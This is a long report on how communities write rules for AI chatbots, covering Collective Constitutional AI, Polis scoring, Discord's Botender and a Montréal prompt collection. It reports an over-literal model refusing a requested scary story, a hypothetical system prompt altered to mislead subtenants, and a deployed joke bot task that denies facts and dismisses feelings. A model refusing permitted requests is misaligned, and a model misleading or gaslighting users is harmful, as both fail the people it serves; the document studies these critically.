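Something similar could happen with the tenants' chatbot. Suppose several committee members sublet rooms and change the system prompt so that the chatbot gives vague answers about subtenants' rights. A subtenant who got a polite, vague answer would have no obvious reason to suspect the committee.

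### When outsiders intervene

Editors began complaining about the Croatian administrators around 2007. Some complaints became public "requests for comment" on Meta-Wiki, a site for matters that affect several Wikimedia projects. One request opened in October 2019 and was still open at Christmas, when The Signpost (2019) reported that a proposal to close it was unlikely to be adopted quickly. A separate request ended in a global ban for the group's leader in November 2020. Volunteers did most of the work of removing the group, although The Record's headline credits the Foundation with the ban.

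The Foundation published its assessment the following June, calling the failure of the request system a significant weakness in how the movement governs itself. The Foundation's head of trust and safety conceded to Smallbones that the Foundation had not adequately understood some of the risks. By then, disaffected editors were returning and rewriting articles. One said that editors could now write about Croatia's minority languages, which the old administrators would never have allowed. But the new administrators spent much of their time dealing with vandalism, and in October 2022 the edition's blocking policy was still a proposal.

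The Foundation acted more forcefully on Chinese Wikipedia in 2021. It said a user group had infiltrated the administrators by canvassing for votes outside the site, and that some users had been physically harmed, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2021). It banned seven users and warned twelve others about canvassing, and some of the banned users could appeal to a review committee (HKFP's *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021)). Waiting for a long public discussion would have been irresponsible if people were in danger.

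The Foundation also used global bans in the Serbian case. It says that such bans are a last resort and need extensive review and approval by several staff members, but editors had no public evidence to judge these bans by. Some protested in an open letter, and three more administrators gave up their powers. The Foundation may have had good reasons, including the safety of people who complained, but the community couldn't learn from a decision without an explanation.

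A supervisor strong enough to stop a captured leadership can also overrule a community that has done nothing wrong. A weak supervisor leaves local rules in place, but can't protect the minority from whoever enforces them. A minority veto would not have helped much on Croatian Wikipedia, because the administrators could have blocked the people entitled to use it.

One partial solution is to limit outsiders to protecting the constitutional rules. A tenants' federation might restore a suspended member's vote or order a new committee election, but leave the chatbot's instructions to the association. This would handle fake votes and improper blocks fairly well. It would be harder to apply to the Jasenovac article, where the problem was the content. Outsiders can object to such an article under the few basic principles that Wikipedia's editions share, such as neutrality, but they still have to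 judge what local editors wrote. The federation would likewise need a short list of things that no association may tell its chatbot to do, such as mislead subtenants about eviction.

### What the usual remedies can do

Term limits would have forced the Croatian leader out of the bureaucrat's post, but a friend could have taken it over. Term limits also use up volunteers. If an association has 12 people willing to serve on a committee of five, and each may serve only one two-year term, it will run out of candidates in about five years. A vote of confidence that members can call at any time is probably better for a small group. One steward described a Wikipedia edition where any member can start a process that ends with an administrator standing for re-election.

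Who votes in such a process matters. *Admin abuse leads to mass-desysop proposal on Azerbaijani Wikipedia* (Pythoncoder, 2019) reports that only a majority of that edition's administrators could remove an administrator. Under this rule, six friends among ten administrators could have protected each other indefinitely. The edition also drew complaints about abusive blocks, fake accounts and decisions made in private chats.

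A quick outside appeal would have helped most on Croatian Wikipedia. Under the existing process, people documented abuse for years without getting a decision. An appeal body for the tenants would need a deadline, perhaps a month, and the power to lift a suspension while it considered the case. It should also explain its decisions publicly as far as safety allows.

Public logs make that job easier. Outsiders could see from the edit history what happened to the Jasenovac article. But the group made its decisions in private chats, and the data that a checkuser allegedly fabricated were confidential. The association could publish each change to the chatbot's system prompt, with its date and author, and let someone from the federation inspect any records that must stay private. Someone would still have to read the log, which is hard for outsiders who don't know the language or the local dispute.

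The freedom to leave protects individuals, but it can strengthen the faction they leave behind. Suppose a clique of ten faces 30 other editors. If 24 of the others leave, the clique has a majority of ten to six without recruiting anyone. Croatian editors could move to the Serbo-Croatian edition, and some did, but they couldn't take the readers with them because search engines favoured the national editions. A tenant who stopped using a captured chatbot would have the same problem, since the neighbours would still find it on the association's website and believe its answers.

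## Community Models: three groups write principles for a chatbot

The faction on Croatian Wikipedia won elections by adding fake accounts to its side. That would have been harder under a voting method that required support from every camp. Polis, an open-source website for large online discussions, offers a way to measure such support. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, has used Polis since 2023 to help people write principles for chatbots. The groups that tried it included journalists in Sri Lanka, influencers in Nigeria and Americans returning from long prison sentences. All three finished their principles, but their members then made little use of the chatbots.

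### A public constitution for Claude

CIP's method grew out of an experiment with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had trained Claude partly on an AI constitution, a written set of principles compiled by its own employees. In the training method, called Constitutional AI, a grader model compares two replies to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give replies like the ones picked. In the 2023 experiment, Anthropic and CIP asked roughly 1,000 Americans to supply the principles.

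*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which a survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot runs without this requirement had produced a lot of nonsense. They voted to agree, disagree or pass on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

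The organisers still had many decisions to make. CIP moderated the statements alone and kept 275. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), one statement CIP removed would have restricted people with a criminal record from using AI. The team then ranked the remaining statements by their support in every opinion group and worked down the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. It merged similar statements and reworded them for training, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

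The public's version had 75 principles and the company's had 58, with about half of the ideas overlapping. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and they more often described good behaviour than prohibited bad behaviour. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both lists. Only the company's list has a principle against giving specific legal advice, so a tenants' association that adopted the public's list would have had to add its own rule for legal questions about rent strikes.

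### What changed in the model

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's and the other the company's. The public's model did better in all nine categories of a test of social bias. The test uses questions that give too little information to answer, to see whether the model falls back on stereotypes. Anthropic called the difference clear but small. The two models scored almost the same on general knowledge and language (72.3 percent for the public's model and 72.4 for the company's) and on school mathematics (85.6 and 85.2).

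Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. On harmlessness, they rated the company's model 22 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the models equivalent in their abstract, but report in the results that this gap was barely statistically significant.

The public's model also matched Americans' answers to political survey questions less closely than the company's model did, by two or three percentage points across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often, in line with the public's principles on impartiality.

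None of these tests measured whether the model followed its principles, and some of its replies suggest that it could follow them too literally. One principle favoured the response that was "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model refused and the company's model wrote one. Few people who want a chatbot not to frighten them would object to a scary story that somebody had requested. The refusal is a good example of why a constitution should be evaluated together with the model that applies it, as Clifford and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*.

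The participants had no way to correct this. They were a sample of strangers who took part once, and Anthropic and CIP chose the cut-off, the final wording and the training data. In the terms used by Ostrom's school, the public proposed operational rules but had no collective-choice rule for amending them.

### Learning a rule from choices

An earlier project worked without written principles. 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, sends volunteers to carry surplus food from shops and other donors to places such as food pantries and shelters. A fifth of the recipient organisations were getting 70 percent of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, recruited 23 donors, volunteers, employees and staff of recipient organisations to help design a fairer allocation rule, and 15 of them completed all the individual sessions. Participants chose between pairs of possible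 recipients that differed in distance, local poverty and the time since their last donation. Software inferred how much weight each person gave to these factors, and participants could also set the weights directly. The weights formed a model for each person, which ranked the possible recipients of every donation. If there were ten, each model gave nine points to the recipient it ranked first and none to the one it ranked last. The charity's dispatchers saw the recipients with the highest totals. In a test on past donations, this rule sent more food where the need was greater without increasing travel distance. Staff at the recipient organisations represented the people who ate the food, who had no models of their own.

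### How Community Models works

After the 2023 experiment, CIP hoped that communities around the world would train models for their own needs. Anthropic (2023) likewise told policymakers that the method could be tailored to specific communities. But the Anthropic team doubted that it could have done the training without close help from the method's inventors, so this approach was far out of reach for a group like a tenants' association.

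CIP therefore built a tool that needs no training. CIP's *Community Models* describes it as a website where members propose principles and vote on them through Polis. Principles with high support in every opinion group go into the community's constitution. When somebody asks the chatbot a question, the underlying model goes through four steps:

1. It analyses the question against the constitution.
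2. It drafts a response.
3. It evaluates the draft against the principles.
4. It revises the response before the user sees it.

One of the groups tested existing chatbots with a question from someone on lifelong parole in San Francisco who had been charged with drunk driving and wanted to know what to do. The group wanted a chatbot to recommend contacting a lawyer before the parole officer. In the first step, the model should identify this principle as relevant. If its draft tells the person to call the parole officer immediately, the model should catch the conflict in the third step and put the lawyer first in the fourth.

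This arrangement is closer to a system prompt with a built-in review than to fine-tuning, so a community could change a principle without retraining the model. But each answer takes more computing than a single reply would. The same model also writes and checks the draft, so if it overlooks a principle in the first step, it may well overlook it again in the third. Ostrom's fourth principle calls for monitors who are users or are accountable to them, so members would still need to read some of the answers.

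### Support in every opinion group

Polis finds opinion groups by placing people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then dividing the map into two to five clusters (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, *Polis*, 2021). It leaves out anyone who has voted on fewer than seven statements. Participants don't have to declare a political side, and the software doesn't have to analyze what the statements mean.

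It then estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with a given statement:

*(agree votes + 1) / (all votes + 2)*

Multiplying the estimates for all the groups gives the statement's score, which Small and colleagues call group-aware consensus. The added 1 and 2 prevent hasty conclusions based on a few votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that a group that hasn't voted yet gets an estimate of one half. A group with a single vote in favour gets two-thirds instead of 100 percent.

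Suppose a community has one opinion group of 80 people and another of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Agree in the group of 80 | Agree in the group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4 | 80% | 0.21 |
| B | 60 | 15 | 75% | 0.54 |

For statement A, the estimates are 77/82 (0.94) and 5/22 (0.23), and their product is 0.21. For statement B, they are 61/82 (0.74) and 16/22 (0.73), and their product is 0.54. Under majority rule, both statements would pass and A would rank higher. Group-aware consensus ranks B well ahead because three-quarters of each group support it, while only one-fifth of the smaller group agreed with A.

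The Croatian faction would have found it harder to pass its own rules under this system. Fake accounts that all voted alike would mostly have enlarged the faction's own cluster, and the other clusters would still have had to agree. But a faction that forms a cluster can block almost anything. If a community needed a new rule to restrain its administrators, the administrators' friends might be able to stop it.

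The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. The cut-off in the Anthropic experiment was 0.723, which with two groups means about 85 percent agreement in each. The same level of agreement gives a score of only 0.61 with three groups and 0.44 with five. A community that copied its cut-off from another project could therefore reject principles that most members of every group support.

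In a small community, one person's disagreement can also keep a statement from passing. Suppose 15 tenants vote and the software puts 12 in one group and three in another. A statement that all 15 support scores 13/14 × 4/5, or 0.74, just above the 0.723 cut-off. If one of the three disagrees, the score drops to 0.56. With so few people, it would be easier to read out the objections at a meeting.

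Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) found in *The Structure of Bridging* that the product can also favour a minority too much. In one of their examples, the opinion groups have 70 and 30 members, and 60 of the 100 people support each of two statements. The first statement has the support of 60 percent of each group. The second has the support of everyone in the smaller group but only 30 of the 70 in the larger one. Without the small added numbers, the first scores 0.36 and the second scores 0.43, even though most of the larger group reject the second. Remesh, another discussion platform, scores each statement by its lowest level of support in any group, which would put the first statement ahead.

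Blair and colleagues also tested what happens when people vote on only some of the statements, as is usual on Polis. They hid part of the data from two surveys of French voters, simulating how Polis chooses which statements to show. When few votes remained, the Polis rankings tended to run opposite to the rankings from the full data. In the median Polis conversation they looked at, participants had cast about 15 percent of the possible votes. The Anthropic experiment collected at most 14 percent of the possible votes on its 275 remaining statements, so some principles near the cut-off may have been included or left out by chance. A community of 40 people could avoid this by asking everyone to vote on the same 30 statements.

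The most serious limitation is that the principles leave out issues on which the groups disagree. In the Anthropic experiment, the rejected statements included one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. Leaving both out was reasonable, but users could still ask about such conflicts, and the chatbot would answer according to its other principles and the rest of its training. If tenants and subtenants can't agree on a principle about subletting, the company that trained the model will in effect decide what the chatbot tells them.

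### What the three groups asked for

The Sri Lankan journalists, who covered technology policy, wanted a chatbot that was fluent in Sinhala, Tamil and English and could explain how AI policy would affect different parts of Sri Lankan society. In their principles, they asked for attention to local government, data protection in line with Sri Lankan law, and local examples to explain complicated ideas. Some of this depends more on the model's ability than on its values, since adding a principle about answering in Sinhala doesn't improve the model's Sinhala.

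The Nigerian influencers wanted help with ethical questions in their work, including privacy, misinformation and cultural respect. Their chatbot was supposed to warn them before they did something unethical, respect Nigeria's different cultures and religions, and suggest solutions from within the community before recommending outside help.

The third group, Second Life Project, centred on people re-entering society after long imprisonment. Therapists employed by the parole department could tell parole agents what they heard, so members had few safe places to ask questions. The group's entry in the *Community Model Library*, CIP's public list of these chatbots, mentions extreme isolation and a lack of human touch. Members also wanted to ask about pronouns and gender without offending anyone, as people had discussed these topics very differently when the members went to prison. The group first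 tried Claude and ChatGPT and got "boiler plate answers" similar to the parole department's advice.

The group's most specific principle was that the chatbot should recommend contacting a lawyer before the parole officer. CIP thinks outside experts would probably not have come up with it, and this may be the project's best evidence for asking the people affected. But the principle could do harm if the chatbot applied it without exceptions. Parole conditions can require someone to report an arrest quickly, and a person who spends three days looking for a lawyer might miss the deadline. The group would need a lawyer to check the principle, and would probably have to add a sentence about urgent cases.

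### Why people didn't use the chatbots

CIP reports that all three groups were enthusiastic about writing their constitutions and launched a chatbot, but the same people often didn't use it much afterwards. CIP gives no figures for participation or use, so it's impossible to say how little they used it or whether one group did better than the others.

CIP's main explanation is that it had asked groups to make rules for a tool that people use alone. An influencer who wants advice about a sponsored post can open ChatGPT, explain the situation and ask again if the answer is poor. Current models already adapt well to one person's needs, so people will change their habits only if a chatbot that follows the group's principles is noticeably better than a general one like ChatGPT. CIP cites research on technology adoption that found people mainly take up tools they consider useful. It also concedes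 that it should have worked out earlier how the chatbots would reach their users.

Another explanation is that the principles themselves are too abstract. CIP found that people often named abstract values before concrete needs. They easily agreed on being fair or respectful but found it harder to say what a chatbot should do differently. The 2023 constitution has the same weakness. One of its principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities", which gives a model little guidance.

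The voting method probably makes this worse. Nearly everybody in every group will agree that a chatbot should be respectful, so that statement gets a high score. A statement about when to call a lawyer may divide people, and some will pass because they don't know. The formula includes passes in the total number of votes, so they lower the score. Blair and colleagues suggest that human moderators or a language model could give platitudes less weight in the scoring.

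CIP now recommends starting from questions that existing chatbots get wrong, and some Discord communities that design their own bots also work from concrete cases. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) argues for using both general and contextual principles, and for giving reasons for the contextual ones. For the tenants, a contextual principle might be to warn anyone who asks about withholding rent that they could face eviction, because members have lost their homes this way. If the law changed, a later committee could use that reason to decide whether the principle still made sense.

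The commons cases suggest one more explanation. The three groups wrote principles for chatbots that did not yet exist, so nobody relied on the chatbots or had bad experiences to argue about. Valencia's farmers, in contrast, made rules for canals they already depended on, and Wikipedia's editors restricted AI text after spending years cleaning it up.

### Where nobody can opt out

CIP concludes that collective rules are most useful where decisions affect a whole community and no individual can control the system. Its examples are a school district's AI tutors, a state court's case management tools and a hospital's AI-assisted triage, where a patient can't get to the front of the queue by rewording a question.

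This is plausible, and WeBuildAI gives it some support. A food pantry can't get a better allocation by typing a different prompt, so it has a reason to care about the shared rule. Participants trusted the rule they had helped build and considered it fair. But they were a small group of volunteers, and WeBuildAI did not compare them with people who had made rules for a personal chatbot.

CIP's own pilots don't test the conclusion either, because all three were personal chatbots. Collective principles didn't lead to much use of those chatbots, but the pilots can't show whether the same principles would have done better in a hospital. The chatbots may have been slower or less capable than ChatGPT, in which case a school tutor built the same way would also disappoint people. Usage figures wouldn't reveal this, since pupils would have to use the tutor whether or not it was any good. A school would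 have to look at wrong answers, complaints, and whether pupils from different groups got equally good help.

Second Life Project also suggests that CIP's distinction is a little too sharp. Someone on parole can ask any chatbot whether to call a lawyer first, but a person who has just left prison after 25 years may not know to ask. A shared principle passes on the experience of people who have been through parole, even though each person uses the chatbot alone. New tenants could benefit in the same way from what long-time members know about the landlord. So collective rules may also be worth writing for personal tools if some members know much more than others about what can go wrong.

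Moving to institutions also poses a practical difficulty. The three groups could write whatever they liked because hardly anyone else had a stake in their chatbots. A school district has legal responsibility for its AI tutors, a contract with a supplier and a budget. Parents could spend months writing a constitution that the district then ignores. People who can't opt out of a tool have the most need for collective rules, but they often have the least power to make them. For an institutional pilot to be a fair test, the district would have to agree in advance which parts of the constitution it would follow and who could overrule the parents.

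The tenants' association is in an easier position because it controls its own chatbot's prompt, and an individual member can't change what the chatbot tells the neighbours. Before writing a full set of principles, it could try a small version of the side-by-side comparison that CIP recommends. Volunteers could collect 50 real questions, get the chatbot's answers with and without a few draft principles, and ask members to pick the better answer without knowing which was which. If members had no preference, the association could skip the vote.

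### No amendments

CIP doesn't report that any of the three groups amended its principles, or say who would have had the authority to do so. The software would have made an amendment fairly easy, because members could have proposed new statements and voted again, and the chatbot could have used the result without any training.

Low use probably explains much of this. People usually want to change a rule after it gives a bad result, and a chatbot that few people use gives few bad results. English Wikipedia replaced its two-sentence rule on AI articles within four months because editors kept finding text it didn't cover. The pilots therefore give almost no evidence on Ostrom's third principle, that the people affected by rules should be able to take part in changing them. They do show that people with no special training can write a first set of principles.

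## Discord communities that design their own bots

Communities on the chat platform Discord gather in "servers", each with its own channels. Many servers have bots that welcome newcomers, answer common questions or warn people who misbehave. Outsiders usually build these bots and offer few settings. If one member can program, that person often ends up deciding what the bot does. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets members write a shared bot's behaviour together in plain English. CIP's three groups wrote principles for chatbots that people use alone, whereas a Discord bot replies in front of everyone in the channel.

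### One rule, from proposal to live bot

In a server of five close friends, somebody proposed a joke task called "gaslight", after the practice of making people doubt their own judgement. Every Botender task has a trigger, which defines when the bot should reply, and an action, which defines how. The trigger for gaslight covered messages that mentioned the bot and, for example, asked for a fact, challenged its logic or said the writer was upset. The action was for the bot to deny accurate facts, contradict its earlier answers and dismiss people's feelings as irrational.

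A new proposal gets its own web page and a discussion thread on Discord. The software then generates five test cases, each with an invented message and the reply that the bot would actually give. It looks for three kinds of weakness:

- vague wording, such as "inappropriate language", which members and the model may understand differently
- narrow wording, such as a list of banned words that misses other insults
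- side effects on the community, such as rules so strict that newcomers stop posting

For each kind of problem, a language model picks out a suspicious phrase and writes a message meant to expose the problem. After the bot replies, another check discards cases that don't clearly illustrate it. In a test case for gaslighting, a newcomer might say they are upset that nobody answered their introduction, and the bot might call them unreasonable.

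Members mark each reply as good or bad, and the software saves the case. Any member with access can rewrite the trigger or the action, but must rerun the tests and judge at least one case before saving the edit. The software also reruns the saved cases, so members can see whether fixing one reply has made another worse. By default, a proposal can go live once it has three upvotes, and members must judge at least one saved case before voting.

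One of the friends told the researchers that the gaslight task's replies were "in general invalidating of ones feelings" and that the group hesitated to approve it. Kuo and colleagues give this as an example of test cases leading people to decide against a proposal, but they also list gaslight among the deployed tasks, and its action still includes calling emotions irrational. The friends apparently deployed it despite their doubts, which is reasonable enough if all five understand it as a joke. They also deployed a task that answers half of all messages about mental health with "It is what it is." Neither the tests nor the vote would have done much to help a friend who was really in distress.

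After a task goes live, the task's name appears with each reply, so members know which rule to amend. They see the bot's mistakes by reading the channel, much as Valencia's farmers saw water theft while waiting for their turn. A tenants' association could get some of this benefit by putting its chatbot in a shared channel, at least for questions that aren't private.

### Whether the test cases find real problems

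Before trying Botender on real servers, Kuo and colleagues tested its case generator in an online survey of 90 people with experience of online groups. Each participant received one of nine bot instructions and compared five of Botender's cases with five ordinary test cases, also written by a language model, without knowing which set was which. Most said Botender's set revealed more ways to improve the instructions. One person remarked that an ordinary case "shows the bot doing its job correctly".

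The ratings of individual cases differed less. Botender's cases averaged 4.1 for how far they revealed room for improvement, compared with 3.5 for the ordinary cases. They averaged 3.9 for whether people might disagree about the reply, compared with 3.2.

The comparison probably favours Botender somewhat. The researchers chose the nine instructions to have the kinds of weakness that Botender's generator looks for, three for each kind, so the gap might be smaller for instructions with other faults. Participants also only guessed whether other people would disagree. They were strangers to one another, and a reply that looks rude to them may be normal on a particular server.

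### Five days on six servers

The field study had 31 participants on six servers. They deployed 69 tasks.

| Server | Members | Participants | Proposals | Tasks deployed | Saved cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close friends | 5 | 5 | 32 | 18 | 166 |
| Fans of an indie band | 17 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Research lab | 27 | 6 | 23 | 10 | 204 |
| Gaming group from a larger community | 50 | 6 | 37 | 17 | 183 |
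| Friends who play games | 66 | 5 | 28 | 16 | 165 |
| Student hackathon club | 429 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 68 |
| Total | 594 | 31 | 137 | 69 | 800 |

Most tasks were jokes, greetings or simple information. The band's bot told fans where to buy records, and the lab's bot explained how to get into the building. On one gaming server, the bot answered angry messages in the voice of an old cowboy calming his horse.

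Participants recorded a reason for each edit to a proposal, attributing 59 percent of edits to specific cases and 37 percent to general issues. Botender generated 95 percent of the 800 saved cases, and members typed in the rest. However, the software required people to judge a case before saving an edit, and the generated cases were already on the screen. The study had no comparison group designing bots without test cases, so it can't show how much the cases improved the result.

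On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average rating of 6.1 to the statement that the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture. They rated the usefulness of the test cases at 6.3 for finding improvements and 5.5 for revealing differences of opinion. Thirty of the 31 participants said they would like to keep using Botender.

These answers came after five days, and the researchers paid each participant $100. Everyone had to create or edit at least one proposal a day, for a total of at least 155 creations or edits over the study. Each group also had to deploy three tasks suited to its community. The band's fans and the hackathon club deployed exactly three, plus a greeting that comes with Botender. So the activity figures don't show how much people would do without payment. CIP's groups had also been enthusiastic while writing their principles.

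Some of the deployed tasks could not have worked. This version of Botender handles one message at a time and remembers nothing, but one task required it to remember the details of members' plans, and another required it to summarize the previous day's messages. The test cases were unlikely to expose such errors, because the researchers had instructed the generator to reject scenarios that required abilities the bot lacked. Members can vote for a rule without realizing that the bot can't follow it, so the tenants should ask someone who knows the tool's limits to read each proposal before the vote.

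Tasks that members approved separately can also conflict. On the 50-member server, one task answered positive messages with something uplifting and a Chinese proverb, while another answered overly positive messages with hostile remarks about the futility of everything. If a message fits several triggers, a language model chooses one, so the members had in effect left the model to determine which messages were overly positive. A participant from the close friends' server asked for tests that would reveal such conflicts.

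The study did not test sanctions. The bot could post a reminder to be kind, but it could not delete a message or suspend a member. It had no memory and couldn't tell a first offence from a fifth, so graduated sanctions were impossible unless a person kept count. Five days was also too short to find out who would maintain 18 tasks after a few months, or what would happen if OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.1, the model that ran the bot.

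### Why cases reveal disagreement

People can agree on a sentence while picturing different situations. Nearly every tenant would want the chatbot to be careful with legal questions, but might disagree about whether it should explain how to deduct a boiler repair from the rent. Someone who fears eviction will want it to refuse, while someone who has paid for three repairs will want the explanation. A vote on the word "careful" wouldn't reveal this disagreement, which is partly why CIP's groups ended up with abstract principles.

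In *PolicyCraft*, an earlier system (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), members record whether the current rule allows a case, then vote on whether it should be allowed. If the rule allows something that most members would forbid, its wording needs work. If members disagree about the case itself, rewording the rule won't settle the matter, and they have to discuss it.

The researchers tested PolicyCraft in two university classes whose students were writing rules on using AI in coursework. In each class, they randomly assigned students to the full system or to a version without the tools for cases. Everybody started with the same three rules, one of which let students use AI for programming if they credited it. The groups with cases also saw a case about an invented student, Priya, who credits the AI for her code but can't explain what the code does. In the smaller class, the group with cases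 kept the rule and added that students should show they understood the code. The group without cases only specified where in the code the credit should go. The instructors had written Priya's case, so this improvement was partly due to them.

The table shows how many rules won strong support, meaning that upvotes exceeded downvotes by more than half the size of the group. If everyone voted, a rule would need more than three-quarters of the votes.

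| Class | With case tools | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Larger class, 42 students | 14 of 19 rules (74%) | 7 of 31 (23%) |
| Smaller class, 26 students | 8 of 11 rules (73%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |

In the smaller class, the two groups produced almost the same number of popular rules, and the main difference was that the group with cases wrote fewer unpopular ones. The votes were also less divided. To measure this, Kuo and colleagues used Shannon entropy,

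*−(u log₂ u + d log₂ d)*,

where *u* and *d* are the shares of upvotes and downvotes. An even split scores 1, a vote of 18 to 1 scores about 0.3, and a unanimous vote scores 0. The averages with and without case tools were 0.47 and 0.64 in the larger class, and 0.27 and 0.50 in the smaller.

Other students, who had not helped write the rules, rated the results, and their ratings showed no significant difference in quality. Some thought the rules written with cases were clearer about what students could do, but others found them too long to keep track of. A tenants' association could avoid some of this difficulty by keeping the rule short and printing two or three decided cases below it.

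In the larger class, students with the case tools also wrote a "3-Strike System" for people who broke the rules. The penalties start with halving the mark for the assignment and rise to zero marks and disciplinary referral. The first penalty is harsh by the standards of Valencia's farmers. The same group banned instructors from using AI to generate generic grades and feedback, except on work graded only for completion. Only the group without case tools passed a rule that the class should regularly review its AI policies. Discussing particular cases seems a good way to write operational rules, but it may not remind people to decide how they will change them. The instructors had the final say, because they edited the popular rules into the official course policy.

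### Who decides how to decide

The threshold of three upvotes is a majority on a server of five people, but less than 1 percent of the members on the hackathon club's server. Only the six participants there used Botender to design the bot. A community can change the threshold, but an administrator has to install Botender and decide who else may take part.

The one participant who didn't want to keep using Botender had more administrative rights than other members and wanted to remove tasks without waiting for upvotes. Kuo and colleagues point out that the software could allow this if the upvote threshold were set to one and only a single administrator could edit. Botender would then be an ordinary bot with a good testing page, because one person would control it. The administrator had a point about speed, since a task that insults newcomers shouldn't stay live until three people log in and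 vote. The community could let one officer suspend a task immediately and require a vote to remove it permanently.

*PolicyKit* (Zhang, Hugh and Bernstein, 2020) had already gone further by letting online groups program the decision procedure itself. It draws on Ostrom's levels of rules and treats a rule change as another action that rules can govern. A group starts with majority voting on rule changes and can replace it with elections, juries or something else. In one example, a new channel name needs approval from two of three randomly chosen members within two days.

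How easily a faction can pass a task depends heavily on the procedure. Suppose 15 of a server's 50 members want a task that the other 35 oppose. With a threshold of three upvotes, the 15 can pass it whenever they like. A random jury of three would contain at least two of them about 21 percent of the time, so they would usually lose. But if they could propose the task five times, with a new jury each time, they would have about a 69 percent chance of winning at least once. A group that uses juries therefore needs a limit on repeat proposals.

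PolicyKit requires someone who can write code, which gives programmers extra influence. Administrators can still uninstall it, and the platform's terms override the group's decisions. Zhang and colleagues showed that the software could carry out many procedures but left long-term trials with real communities to later work. Botender is far easier to use, but community members mostly use it to write operational rules, and they may not control the settings that affect how those rules are changed.

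### AI help with writing the rules

Writing the first draft is also hard, and a chatbot can help. For *Creating Group Rules with AI*, Nayak, Shahid and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 administrators of WhatsApp groups in India, each from a different group. Eleven of the groups were informal, mostly friends or family, and the others included university classes and a neighbourhood association. In sessions of about an hour, the administrators drafted rules with Meta AI, the chatbot built into WhatsApp, then reacted to mock-ups in which an AI assistant read the group's messages, suggested new rules and warned offenders. None of this ran in a real group, so the study covers only what administrators expected.

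One administrator who found it hard to put things into words valued the chatbot's phrasing. Another ran a support group for people with albinism, which affects vision, and members often sent voice messages. The chatbot suggested keeping these short, slow and clear, a rule the administrator had not thought of.

But the chatbot also offered every type of group generic rules, such as being respectful and inclusive. It typically produced 12 to 15 rules at first, which the administrators had to adapt to their groups. The neighbourhood administrator changed a ban on advertising so that residents could still promote their own businesses. The administrator of one friends' group deleted a rule on permanent bans, expecting the others to mock him for posting written rules at all.

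Many administrators didn't think they had the right to let an AI tool read the group's messages without the members' consent. Some wanted to discuss suggested rules with their co-administrators or the whole group before adopting them. Administrators of close-knit groups generally preferred to warn friends themselves, but a woman who ran a large, mostly male student group thought having the AI send warnings might protect her from harassment.

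The study offers some evidence that AI help widens participation, but mainly among people who already have the power to write rules. Ordinary members did not take part. Botender went further, since members who couldn't program wrote and amended tasks, but 563 of the 594 members across the six servers had no part in designing the bot.

Nayak and colleagues did not measure how similar the finished rules were, so it is harder to judge whether AI help makes different groups' rules more alike. Generic suggestions tend to have that effect, especially if a busy administrator accepts the first draft. But administrators often copied rules from other groups before they had chatbots, so the rules may already have been fairly similar.

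It may be safer to have AI raise objections than write the rules. Botender's generator mainly supplied difficult situations, and the tasks on the six servers were very different. But the generator also relied on a description of the community, which by default called it friendly, collaborative and welcoming. None of the groups changed that description, so the research lab and the close friends got test cases based on the same idea of a good community.

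Researchers could test this directly with a few dozen tenants' associations. Some would draft their rules alone, some with a chatbot that writes a first version, and some with a chatbot that only supplies difficult cases. The researchers could then compare how similar the rules were within each group and count how many members besides the secretary had edited the rules.

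## Montréal's shared collection of prompts

Residents of a city rarely see the instructions that its staff give a language model before asking it to summarise a consultation or compare two street plans. A planner may have written these prompts once, and colleagues may have copied them from project to project. In *Prompt Commons*, Mushkani (2025), an urban researcher at the Université de Montréal, proposed keeping them in a public collection that residents' groups write, review and amend. Mushkani turned all eight of Ostrom's design principles into procedures for the collection and ran a pilot with prompts from Montréal.

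### What the collection holds

Each prompt is a short piece of plain text with a record attached. The record lists the group or groups the author belongs to, the place the prompt concerns, the value it is meant to promote, and every change since the first version. A hypothetical prompt tells the model to treat a step-free route as essential when it compares street designs. Its record would give "disability advocacy" as the author group, a neighbourhood as the place and "accessibility" as the value. The record might also show that an earlier version had "desirable" instead of "essential", and who changed it and why.

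The procedure for changes comes from open-source programming. Somebody proposes new wording in public, others comment, and a maintainer accepts or declines it with a recorded reason. Mushkani compares three regimes:

| Regime | How a prompt gets in | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Any registered contributor adds it | Maintainers, but only for spam or safety |
| Curated | It passes a public checklist, and maintainers apply quotas for author groups and topics | Maintainers |
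| Veto-enabled | As in the curated regime | Maintainers, or an organisation representing a minority |

The checklist limits a prompt to 60 words and rules out hate speech and personal information. It also requires a counter-prompt that promotes an opposing value. The entry on step-free routes would need a counter-prompt, perhaps one on keeping down the cost of roadworks, so that people discussing the collection can see what might be lost by following the first prompt.

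### One disputed prompt

Suppose a neighbourhood association contributes a prompt favouring street designs that discourage loitering. The prompt passes the checklist, and a planner uses it when asking about a square outside a metro station. The model recommends removing the benches. A seniors' organisation finds the recommendation in a consultation document and flags it as harmful, because its members can't walk from the metro to the clinic without sitting down.

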